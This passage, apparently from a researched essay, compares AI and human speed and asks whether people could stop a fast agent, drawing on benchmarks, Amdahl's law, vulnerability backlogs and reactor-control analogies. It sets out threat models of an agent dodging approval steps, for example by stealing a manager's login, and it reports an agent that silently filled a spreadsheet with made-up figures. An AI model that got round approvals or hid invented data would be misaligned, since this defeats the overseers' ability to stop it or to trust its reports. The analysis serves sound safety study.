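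He also argued that serial speed tends to fall as a system becomes more general. Computers multiply whole numbers at least 10 billion times as fast as people do, but their speed advantage in writing text is far smaller. A language model with fewer layers writes faster but less well, and GPT-3.5 took less time per token than the more capable GPT-4. If GPT-4 thinks faster than people because it writes faster, then a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4 because it multiplies faster.

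Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of early 2024 thought faster than people. He didn't rule out that later models could, but he thought throughput was a better guide to their effects. A chip can work on many requests during the same 20 milliseconds. By his estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, roughly as many as one H100, the A100's successor, so matching the world's eight billion brains would take about eight billion H100s. He would accept that AI's thinking had become faster than humanity's in an important sense if all the world's AI systems together did far more arithmetic than those brains.

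Erdil calculated how fast existing chips run existing models, while Yudkowsky and Soares estimated what someone could in principle build. His objection is a good reason not to expect a ratio of 10,000 from hardware like today's, but it doesn't show that later hardware couldn't reach one.

### How much faster the hardware could get

One reader commented under Erdil's post that a computer chip uses about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01, a 100,000-fold difference. Chip designers usually turn extra power into speed, so the brain's computations could probably run far faster on silicon. This supports a high upper limit on AI speed, provided that somebody first works out which computations matter.

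Another reader, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, proposed giving every connection in a network its own circuit, so that calculations don't have to share hardware. Such a machine might run one to two million times as fast as the brain, but a model of GPT-3.5's assumed size would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as an H100. Erdil called the idea speculative. Signals take time to cross that much silicon, and each layer of the model still needs the output of the one before it. The engineer didn't expect anyone to build it, because companies can earn more from slower systems that share hardware.

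*Inference economics of language models* (2025) presents a mathematical model of the trade-off between a language model's serial speed and the cost of each token. An AI provider can generate one customer's text faster by spreading the work over more chips or serving fewer customers at once, but each token then costs more.

Gwern argued in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, an essay on the technology of 2025, that models were still far from their speed limits. Cerebras chips were already running a mid-sized model at 1,500 tokens a second, 30 times the speed Erdil had calculated. Gwern listed ways to make models faster, such as building a model's weights permanently into a chip, running the chip hotter, training the model to reason in fewer words and designing programming languages that need fewer tokens. He wouldn't be surprised if combining them all eventually cut a programming task from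 1.5 seconds to about 10 milliseconds. Some of these methods shrink the model or shorten the task, so they would raise the speed ratio only if the work stayed as good. Gwern doubted that anyone would need complicated programs written that quickly.

The companies with the strongest models have not yet sold anything close to this. In early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest intelligence scores on Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, 60 and 59, though the list didn't yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Gemini 4 Carbon produced 89 tokens a second, Claude Opus 5.5 produced 94, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra produced 67. All three speeds are less than twice the 50 tokens a second that Erdil calculated almost three years earlier. At his rate of conversion, they equal 27 to 38 words a second.

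Some models are much faster. Celeris-1 produced 1,581 tokens a second and Mercury 2.5 produced 1,178, though neither had an intelligence score. The fastest model with a score, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, produced 428 tokens a second and scored 14. That fits Erdil's trade-off, but not every model does. Kimi K3.1 Pro was slower than any of the leaders, at 30 tokens a second, yet scored only 46.

Output speed also leaves out how long a model thinks before it answers. At its lowest effort setting, Claude Opus 5.5 took 11 seconds to begin its answer and scored 35. At its highest, it took more than ten minutes and scored 59, although it produced tokens slightly faster. Developers have improved their models largely by having them think for longer, which uses up some of the time that faster hardware saves.

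### Agents timed against people

Researchers have also timed whole tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, mostly in software. Agents take fewer actions because they can often write a program in one go and have less to look up. Many also write code faster. METR doesn't publish exact times because they vary greatly with which company runs the model and how the agent is set up.

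METR is better known for its "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an agent can complete with a given reliability. An agent with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The time horizon doesn't measure the agent's speed, and the agent might need ten minutes or all day for the same task. The experts are new to each project, as a freelancer would be, so the agent's lead over an employee who already knew the code would be smaller.

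The most detailed comparison is *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (October 2025), by Wang, Shao and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. They hired 48 people to do 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and gave the same tasks to four agents. They reported that the agents were "88.3% faster", meaning that they took 88.3 per cent less time on the tasks that both agents and people completed. The agents therefore took 11.7 per cent of the human time, which makes them about 8.5 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.117).

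The agents also took 96.4 per cent fewer actions. Together, the two figures mean that each agent action lasted about three times as long as each human one. This is partly due to how actions are counted, since an agent might write a whole file in one action while a person might only type a short phrase. But it fits METR's explanation that agents save time mainly by taking fewer steps.

The agents' work was worse than people's. Their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower, and the ratio of 8.5 leaves out the tasks they failed. One agent could not read some scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. Some of the 48 workers chose to use AI themselves. Those who handed it a whole task were 17.7 per cent slower than those who worked without it, largely because they had to check and correct the results. In one data-analysis task, a person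 found the files that an agent had failed to find, and the agent did the rest. This took 68.7 per cent less time than a person needed alone, a ratio of about 3.

When agents have to use a screen as people do, they are often slower than people:

- Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClawBench*, tested agents on everyday jobs such as booking appointments on real websites. The median time was 266 seconds for people and 593 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most successful of the eight models, which completed a third of the tasks.
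- *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on individual parts of a screen's interface. The fastest agent took 3.7 times as long as a person and the slowest 21.5 times as long. Both used small, cheap models.
- Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Realtime-Bench*, had people and agents play games that didn't wait for them. People acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. People won 72 per cent of the time, against 31.7 per cent for the best agent.

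The way agents work explains much of the difference. Agents in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study wrote programs for nearly everything, even design. An agent that clicks through a website has to take a screenshot, send it to the model, wait for a decision and then repeat the process. *cua-speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang et al., 2026) found that agents finished sooner if they planned several actions at once. GPT-6 Astra, at a high effort setting, averaged 127 seconds on a set of desktop tasks when it could do this, and 183 seconds when it had to look at the screen after every action. The fastest agents that scored well were fast because they needed fewer tokens, not because they produced tokens unusually quickly.

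For the longer tasks that stronger models can now do, completion times are available for AI but not for people. Artificial Analysis estimated from token counts and typical output speeds that its office tasks took Claude Opus 4.8 about 23 minutes on average and GPT-5.5 about 11 minutes at a high effort setting, with only about 12 per cent of the time spent on tools. On the assumption that a professional would need an eight-hour day for the same task, the models would be about 21 and 44 times as fast.

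Even the AI's time in such a comparison is uncertain. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's time as about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of long computer tasks. Aggarwal and colleagues measured about 15 minutes for the same model on a selection of those tasks, with a similar score. OpenAI's figure is based on simulated delays, and the two tests may have used different settings.

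The table gives each ratio as human time divided by AI time, so a figure below 1 means that the AI was slower.

| Source | Date | Comparison | Kind of speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | 2025 | What physics allows, using existing transistors | Serial | 10,000 |
| Erdil | January 2024 | A large model and a fast typist | Serial | About 20 |
| Artificial Analysis | November 2026 | Three leading models and the same typist | Serial | About 27 to 38 |
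| METR | 2026 | Mostly software tasks that agents complete | Time to finish | "Several" |
| Wang and colleagues | October 2025 | Office tasks that both completed | Time to finish | About 8.5 |
| Zhang and colleagues | April 2026 | Everyday tasks on websites | Time to finish | 0.45 |
| *ComponentBench* | August 2026 | Small tasks on a screen | Time to finish | 0.05 to 0.27 |
| Tang and colleagues | October 2026 | Games in real time | Time between actions | 0.08 to 0.3 |

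The ratios measured for whole tasks are well below the 50 in Aguirre's analogy. In the earlier example, people who needed 3.5 hours to respond could stop a plan containing 100 hours of work unless the agent's ratio was above about 29. At a ratio of 8.5, the agent would need nearly 12 hours, leaving them more than enough time. But if ten copies could divide the work evenly, they would finish in about 70 minutes. An agent attacking computer systems would also work mostly by writing commands and programs, so the higher ratios are a better guide to that danger than the times for clicking through websites.

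### Speed and quality of thought

In 1993, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. If it wouldn't, a system that cannot do a task slowly will not learn to do it just by running faster. This objection applies to every ratio in the table.

Tang and colleagues separated speed from quality by running the same tasks with the clock stopped while the model thought. The tasks included games, as well as shopping and bidding on simulated websites. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each completed 70 per cent of the tasks with the clock stopped, but only 14 and 24 per cent respectively when it kept running. These models could usually work out what to do, but not soon enough. Jev 1.13 had the opposite problem. It usually decided in under a second, but succeeded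 in all three attempts on only 8 per cent of the tasks.

Thinking less can also make an agent slower. When Aggarwal and colleagues set Gemini 3 Flash Preview to think less, it took an average of 492 seconds per desktop task, compared with 268 at the middle setting, and its score fell from 57.6 to 33.6 per cent. It wrote fewer tokens but kept repeating actions that didn't work, such as trying to enter text in a spreadsheet with keyboard shortcuts. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, agents often solve simple, cheap tasks faster than people, but fall behind as the tasks get harder and the budgets larger.

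Gwern thinks speed can make up for some lack of intelligence, especially against an opponent. His essay gives the example of a robot hand that always wins at rock-paper-scissors without any strategy, because its camera sees which shape the other player is forming and the hand responds before the player has finished. In financial markets, a trader who is faster by a tiny fraction of a second may win most of the trades. A virus has very little intelligence but can reproduce faster than its victims can respond. In each case the faster side already has a move that works, and speed lets it make that move first. Speed doesn't help Vinge's dog in this way, because the dog is trying to have an idea that is beyond it.

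The mathematical results of 2026 show that Vinge's comparison doesn't fit today's AI in every field. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI, Claude. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove the hypothesis, which dates from 1859, so lack of time probably wasn't the obstacle. The proof is strong evidence about the quality of AI's mathematical thinking. But it doesn't show how much faster AI works, because nobody has proved the hypothesis without AI. It also doesn't show how much of the success came from having better ideas and how much from trying more of them.

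Mathematics also gives fast systems an advantage, because a computer can check formal proofs. A system can make a thousand attempts at a proof and keep the one that works. Gwern suggests that running ten copies of a small, fast model and keeping the best answer might match a model ten times as large. This works only if a person or program can tell which answer is best. An agent trying to break into a computer can usually tell at once whether an attempt has worked, so extra speed lets it try more, but an agent planning a company's strategy may have to wait months to find out whether an idea was good.

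## Whether faster thought produces faster action in the world

Many critics of the claim that nobody could control advanced AI reply that bottlenecks would hold an agent up however fast it thought.

### Amdahl's law

Engineers use a formula called Amdahl's law to work out how much a bottleneck matters. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument behind it in 1967, about machines that divide a calculation among several processors. To apply it to an agent, let *p* be the share of a project's time that goes on thinking, and *s* the number of times faster that thinking becomes. Then

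*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).*

Suppose a project takes nine weeks of thinking and one week of waiting for deliveries, so that *p* is 0.9. If thinking becomes 50 times as fast, the nine weeks shrink to about 30 hours, but the deliveries still take a week. The project now takes a little over eight days, about 8.5 times as fast as before. If half of the ten weeks had been waiting, *p* would be 0.5, and even infinitely fast thinking could only double the speed.

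Once thinking is this fast, speeding it up further hardly helps. In the project with one week of waiting, raising *s* from 50 to 100 would increase the overall speed-up only from 8.5 to 9.2. Halving the wait for deliveries instead would increase it to 14.7.

The earlier equation for the time until irreversible harm expresses the same law in hours. The harmful plan in that example involved 100 hours of work and 24 hours of waiting, so a person would need 124 hours. An agent with a speed ratio of 50 would do the work in 2 hours but still wait 24, so it would finish in 26 hours, only 4.8 times as fast as the person.

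Amdahl's law assumes that the faster thinker follows the same plan, but a better thinker might find a plan with fewer waits. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University searched for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and an AI agent called Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped, but two of the agent's blocked the scarring. Five drugs are too few to prove much, but they illustrate how better choices can reduce the number of failed tests a laboratory runs.

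A hostile agent would have another reason to avoid delays, because they give people time to stop it. It might prefer a plan that required ten times as much thinking but no deliveries, since thinking would take it so little time.

### How slowly technology spreads

Narayanan and Kapoor apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, getting people to use them, and reorganising firms and laws around them. They think each stage has its own speed limit, so AI's largest economic effects will take decades however fast invention becomes.

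Their main historical example is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

Concern about safety further slows the development and use of AI. Epic, which makes software for hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a prediction is useful only before that happens. Self-driving cars also improved slowly, over more than two decades, because developers could not let them learn by crashing. In contrast, the program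 AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself.

In reply, the AI Futures Project said it expects the least cautious users to determine how fast AI is adopted. It cited a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. None of these people had to rebuild their workplace before using it. The group also pointed out that some teenagers can drive passably after 10 or 20 hours of practice. It therefore sees the two decades of work on self-driving cars as a sign that those systems learned inefficiently, which later AI could improve on.

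The surveys count people who use AI at all, while Narayanan and Kapoor focus more on how much they use it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. The surveys' figures and theirs can therefore both be right, though all of them are now old.

The reply argues more convincingly that the *AI 2027* scenario depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, governments and armed forces, not on AI spreading everywhere. AI companies face little regulation and know their own products, so they can adopt a new model almost at once. Anthropic's heavy use of Claude to write its own code fits this. The group accepts that factories will take longer, because somebody has to build robots and refit the buildings.

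Slow diffusion helps with control in a limited way. It reduces the number of places where agents have dangerous access, and it gives people years to learn from small accidents. But it gives a firm no extra time once its own agent has started on a harmful plan. A bank could lose its money to its own AI agent even if hardly anyone else in the country used one.

### A superintelligent agent that has to run tests

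Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, examined how far waiting would limit even a superintelligent agent. Hendrik Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer and the University of Tartu, describes an agent's ability to affect the world as

*competence = I × K × C + K × C + C.*

Each letter stands for a score between 0 and 1. *I* is intelligence, which he defines as skill at picking hypotheses that turn out to be right. *K* is the relevant knowledge the agent can already use. *C* is control, or the actions that the agent's tools, permissions and physical access allow. The three terms cover making new discoveries, following known procedures, and having an effect through access alone, as an ignorant person with great authority can.

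An agent with *I* = 1, *K* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.2 has a competence of 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4. Halving its intelligence reduces this to 0.35, while halving its control reduces it to 0.2. Luuk put *C* in every term because he thinks an agent that cannot act or communicate has no effect, so the larger drop follows from his assumption and isn't evidence for it.

His simulation is more informative. An agent searches a pool of hypotheses for ones that will increase its abilities. In the harder versions, most of the hypotheses are useless. The agent picks the best one available with probability *β* and otherwise picks at random. If a share *r* of the pool is useful, its chance of a useful pick is *β + (1 − β)r*. Luuk calls an agent with *β* = 0.9 superintelligent and one with *β* = 0.1 regular. When one hypothesis in ten is useful, their chances are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligent agent progresses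 4.8 times as fast. As useful hypotheses become rarer, its speed advantage approaches a factor of 9, the ratio of the two values of *β*, but never exceeds it.

Intelligence changes which hypothesis an agent tests but not how long the test takes. Luuk set each test to take 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. Even an agent that always picked the best hypothesis needed 902 units to finish in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one.

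He then made some of the steps wait for authorisation. In the digital setting, this cut the superintelligent agent's lead over the regular one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Amdahl's law explains why. The regular agent spends most of its time on useless hypotheses, so the waiting adds proportionately little to its total time, whereas the superintelligent agent wastes almost no time, so the waiting makes up much of its total.

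A smaller lead over a less intelligent agent doesn't by itself make people safe, because they still need enough time to respond. The long physical tests are more reassuring because they provide some of that time. Luuk concludes that a superintelligent agent that had to discover new physical technology would probably take months or years, which he calls an explosion in slow motion.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a superintelligence might infer a lot from little evidence, and so need few tests. Luuk answers that physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but did not detect it until 2012. This shows how long science can take to confirm an idea, but an agent can act on an idea before anyone confirms it. For example, the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without a full test of the design, although its engineers had tested many of the parts.

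Luuk admits that his limits fail if an agent gets round them before people can respond and then uses its new access immediately. He thinks this is most likely where everything is digital, such as automatic money transfers or changes to cloud computers that need only the right login. He proposes putting "physics in the loop", for example by requiring a physical key or approval from several people, but expects commercial pressure to work against such requirements.

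That is a large exception, since current agents do nearly all their work through software. The simulated agents also couldn't forge an authorisation or talk someone into granting one. Luuk responds to the worry about persuasion by saying that a well-designed organisation wouldn't let one deceived employee hand over anything critical. That is true, but it is unclear how many organisations are well designed.

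### What happens to the extra work

Software development provides the best measurements of how much a whole process speeds up when one task gets faster. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

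| What they counted | Output compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases rose by only 30 per cent. If commits are a fair measure of coding speed, this result fits Amdahl's law with coding taking up about 36 per cent of the work. Demirer and colleagues used a more elaborate model, in which people still have to review the code and manage releases. In that model, too, even unlimited automation of the early stages would bring only a limited gain in finished software.

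The gain shrinks again when the software reaches its users. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has increased in most of the four marketplaces the study covers, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. The new apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study includes little of the software that companies write for their own use, which doesn't have to attract customers.

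These results are good evidence about how fast AI will speed up ordinary business, but weaker evidence about a hostile agent. Releases lag because people insist on reviewing code before publishing it, and an agent that wrote a program to break into a computer would skip that review.

Scientists face a similar queue. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that AI saved the scientists surveyed nearly seven hours a week on average. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that 41 per cent of the 637 scientists in the same survey said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage, such as experiments or data collection.

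*Science at the Frontier*, a study for OpenAI by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), found that 98 per cent of the scientists who answered its survey expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, but their expectation may well be right, because Amdahl's law limits a speed-up without preventing one. A longer backlog of untested ideas is also compatible with faster science, since a laboratory could be running more experiments than before and still have ideas left over.

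Google DeepMind describes an extreme case of an idea taking much less time to produce than to confirm. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London spent most of a decade working out how some drug-resistant bacteria spread. When he described the problem to Co-Scientist, it took two days to suggest the answer his team had reached but not yet published. He could recognise the answer as correct because his team had already done the experiments, which anyone else would still have had to do.

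Automated laboratories could shorten some of these waits, but they are expensive. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle certain chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Robots also can't make cells grow faster. An agent trying to invent a new biological weapon would face similar delays, but one following a known recipe could skip much of the research.

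### Security flaws that nobody has fixed

Few physical steps slow an attack on a computer, and agents have already broken into real companies' systems during tests. Defenders can use AI's speed to find flaws before attackers do. AI models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding known software flaws, rose from under 20 per cent at the start of 2025 to over 85 per cent in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

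In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. By early October its models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws, but people had checked only about 6,000 of them, and Anthropic said the bottleneck was its human capacity to check them.

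The queue has grown since then. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). Outside reviewers had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 per cent. They had checked 1,368 of them since late August, or about 20 a day. In roughly the same period the models found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

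Repairs were slower still. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security firm, counted 217 flaws that Anthropic's public record marked as fixed, only 15 of them added since September. Comparing 217 with 37,966 overstates the problem, because most of the 37,966 are possible flaws that nobody has checked or reported. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the review with Anthropic's own figures and found only part of the criticism justified. The public record may also miss some repairs, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own software without adding them to it.

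A later count is somewhat better, but still low. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (30 November 2026) gives 629 confirmed repairs out of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about one in eight.

The maintainers have to confirm that a reported flaw is real, write a fix, make sure it doesn't break anything else and persuade users to install it. AI can help with all of this, but people need some reason to trust the result. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service, saying these did not describe security flaws.

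An attacker, by contrast, needs only one flaw that works against one target. So far, few known attacks have used the flaws in this backlog. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly listed flaws credited to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. But attackers can still use any unrepaired flaw they find independently, and faster AI makes such finds more likely.

### Fast events without a fast agent

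In the security example, people could lose control of events even if every AI system did exactly what they asked. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues more generally that if AI makes technology and society change fast enough, people will have little influence over what happens, and that a future they have not chosen is likely to be bad for them.

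The group lists several kinds of speed. AI systems may act faster than the people they replace, and developers may produce new AI systems faster than earlier inventions of similar importance. AI may also help people invent other things, such as weapons, faster, and society may change faster as a result. Only the first kind requires a fast agent. Suppose ten companies each use an obedient AI tool to design a new kind of drone every month. Each company can switch off its tool, but a regulator that needs two years to write a rule will face 240 new designs by the time it finishes.

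AI Impacts also lists objections. AI may speed up people's ability to detect and respond to dangers as much as it speeds up the dangers. It is unclear how much deliberate steering has helped civilisation survive so far. The argument also seems to apply to many technologies, and it doesn't identify which of them deserve the most worry.

The objection about faster responses is the most important, and the security figures support only half of it. AI has made detection much faster, but repair has not kept up. Repair could catch up if maintainers came to trust AI-written repairs enough to install them without much checking, though they would give up some control by doing so.

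*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that AI will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, and explores what that period might be like for governments. It argues that progress will be this fast because, once AI does as much research as people do, the amount of AI research could continue to grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4 per cent.

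To show what this would mean for decisions, it imagines the history of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if they had had to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a much riskier course.

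A speed-up would cause difficulty because it would be uneven. People would still think at the same speed, and elections and parliamentary sessions would still follow their usual calendars. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares this to living through the last century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Superintelligent advisers might help, but people would still need time to consider their advice, and some of the hardest decisions might come before such advisers existed or before anyone could trust them.

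Amdahl's law gives a reason to doubt the forecast. Even if AI thinks infinitely fast, progress can become ten times as fast only if the steps AI doesn't shorten account for no more than a tenth of the time it takes now. That seems optimistic for medicine, where trials have to follow patients for years. Forethought expects slower gains in drug development and particle physics than in mathematics and computer science, so some fields could differ greatly from the average. Running more laboratories at once could also speed up progress. But even a threefold acceleration would cause problems for a government that takes years to pass a law.

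Forethought recommends making some decisions in advance, such as how countries would share power once AI matches human abilities, and designing new institutions before anyone needs them. Engineers similarly set the limits on a fuel injector before the engine starts, but governments have a harder job because they know much less about what will happen than engineers do.

### Who has to wait

Whether a bottleneck helps people depends on whom it delays. The agent with a speed ratio of 10 needs 10 hours to complete a harmful plan, and people need 3.5 hours to stop it. The table shows the effect of adding a 24-hour wait before the plan can do irreversible harm, before people can stop it, or both.

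| Who has to wait | Harm is irreversible after | People stop the agent after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 hours | 3.5 hours | 6.5 hours to spare |
| The agent | 34 hours | 3.5 hours | 30.5 hours to spare |
| The people | 10 hours | 27.5 hours | 17.5 hours too late |
| Both | 34 hours | 27.5 hours | 6.5 hours to spare |

A delay gives people no advantage over an AI agent if it slows both equally. Code review, for example, can delay the repair of an agent's harmful change as well as the change itself. A bank that holds large transfers overnight gains an advantage, because it can cancel a transfer at any time during the hold. The approval process for new drugs may put people at a disadvantage in an emergency, because it would delay a vaccine but not the release of a virus by someone who never applied for approval.

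An approval step can protect people by slowing an AI agent down, but the same step can harm them if the agent gets around it. For example, an agent might steal a manager's login so that it no longer has to wait for a committee. If its supervisors still need the committee's permission to shut it down, the committee delays only the supervisors.

Organisations can reduce this danger by making it easier to stop an action than to start one. A company might require two managers to approve a large payment but let any employee freeze it. Employees would sometimes freeze legitimate payments, and a company that loses a sale each time will be tempted to take that power away.

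## How fast machines are kept safe, and whether the methods carry over to agents

An employee can freeze a payment only if there is time to act before it goes through. Many machines run too fast for a person to step in like this. In a nuclear reactor, one generation of neutrons can follow another within a thousandth of a second, and a trading firm's computer can send thousands of orders a second. People have run both for decades, with some very expensive failures, and those who expect AI to be governable can point to the methods used to control them.

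### Why a reactor is slower than its neutrons

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases energy and two or three neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of splits that each split causes in the next generation. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. At 1 it holds steady, and above 1 it grows exponentially. At *k* = 1.0006, for example, 10,000 splits lead to 10,006 in the next generation. The speed of that growth also depends on how long a generation lasts.

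More than 99 per cent of the neutrons are prompt, released almost the instant the atom splits. The rest are delayed, released when fragments of the atom break down, about 12.5 seconds later on average. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* gives the delayed share for uranium-235, the main fuel in most reactors, as 0.65 per cent. As long as *k* stays below about 1.0065, prompt neutrons alone cannot keep the reaction going, so it can grow only as the delayed ones are released.

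The first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, shows how much difference this makes. The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built it from graphite and uranium in 1942, under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, gave its multiplication factor as about 1.0006 with all the neutron-absorbing strips removed. *Prompt Neutron Lifetime* explains how to work out how long such a reaction takes to grow about 2.7-fold:

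*growth time = generation time ÷ (k − 1).*

The doubling time is 0.69 times as long. In a pile made mostly of graphite, a prompt neutron takes roughly a thousandth of a second to cause the next split. If every neutron had been prompt, the growth time would have been 0.001 ÷ 0.0006, or 1.7 seconds, and the power would have doubled every 1.2 seconds. But about one neutron in 150 arrived 12.5 seconds late, which raised the average generation time to

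*(0.9935 × 0.001) + (0.0065 × 12.5) = 0.082 seconds.*

That makes the growth time a little over two minutes and the doubling time about 95 seconds. Fermi reported similar figures: with all the strips out, the intensity doubled about every minute, and the "relaxation time" was about two minutes.

*The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, gives the popular account of the reactor's first run, in which the reaction doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes. Those 14 doublings amount to about a 16,000-fold increase. With prompt neutrons alone, the same increase would have taken about 16 seconds, and an operator who paused to think would have acted too late, like Wiener's driver who sees the wall too late to brake.

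Delayed neutrons made the pile easy to run. Fermi found that the relaxation time was about four hours when a control rod was one centimetre from the position that held the reaction steady. To keep the power level constant, an operator only had to move the rod a centimetre or two occasionally, mainly to make up for changes in air pressure.

All this depends on staying inside the 0.65 per cent margin. According to *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, a wartime Los Alamos report, a reaction that prompt neutrons alone can sustain doubles in a small fraction of a second.

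### Shutdown without an operator

Fermi's team relied on an automatic shutdown as well as operators. Catches held two safety rods outside the pile, against the pull of weights. If the neutron intensity passed a set limit, magnets released the catches and the weights pulled the rods in to absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. Fermi's report shows that this device ended the first run, after the power reached about half a watt.

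Later reactors use the same principle with more measurements. Idaho National Laboratory describes a reactor that shuts itself down if the water temperature, the water flow or the time the power takes to double reaches a preset value. The doubling time is especially useful because it can reveal a dangerous rise while the power is still low.

Designers can also make a reaction slow itself. In most reactors, hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons without splitting, and hotter water is worse at slowing neutrons to the speed at which they best split uranium. Both effects reduce *k*. In some research reactors, they are so strong that operators can deliberately push *k* past the prompt limit. Power rises sharply, the fuel heats up, and the reaction subsides before anyone could operate a control.

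The reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 could do the opposite at low power, when boiling in its cooling water sped up the reaction, which boiled more water. Shutting a reactor down does not always make it safe. At Fukushima in 2011, the running reactors stopped automatically when the earthquake struck, but their fuel kept giving off heat. Three of the reactors melted down after the tsunami cut the power to their cooling systems.

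Yudkowsky and Soares draw a different lesson from Chicago. The pile had no containment building, it stood in the middle of a major city, and the people who stacked the bricks included high-school dropouts waiting for the draft. They argue that disaster was avoided "by understanding, not by safety theater." Fermi knew that the reaction would grow exponentially, announced in advance which movement of the rod would start it, and knew why he must not go 0.65 per cent further. They think people are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well as Fermi understood the pile.

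The historical record mostly supports them. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account, quotes a report on delayed neutrons dated 15 May 1942, more than six months before the pile ran. But Fermi's team did not know everything in advance, since the pile reached its critical size at only three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates had called for.

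This error did no harm because the physicists took measurements as they built the pile. From these they calculated a number that would fall to zero when the pile became critical. It was 390 at the 15th layer of bricks, 149 at the 36th and 25 at the 51st, by which point it was clearly going to reach zero at about the 56th. They stopped at the 57th. They had been wrong about where the threshold was, but they knew there was one and could tell when they were getting close to it.

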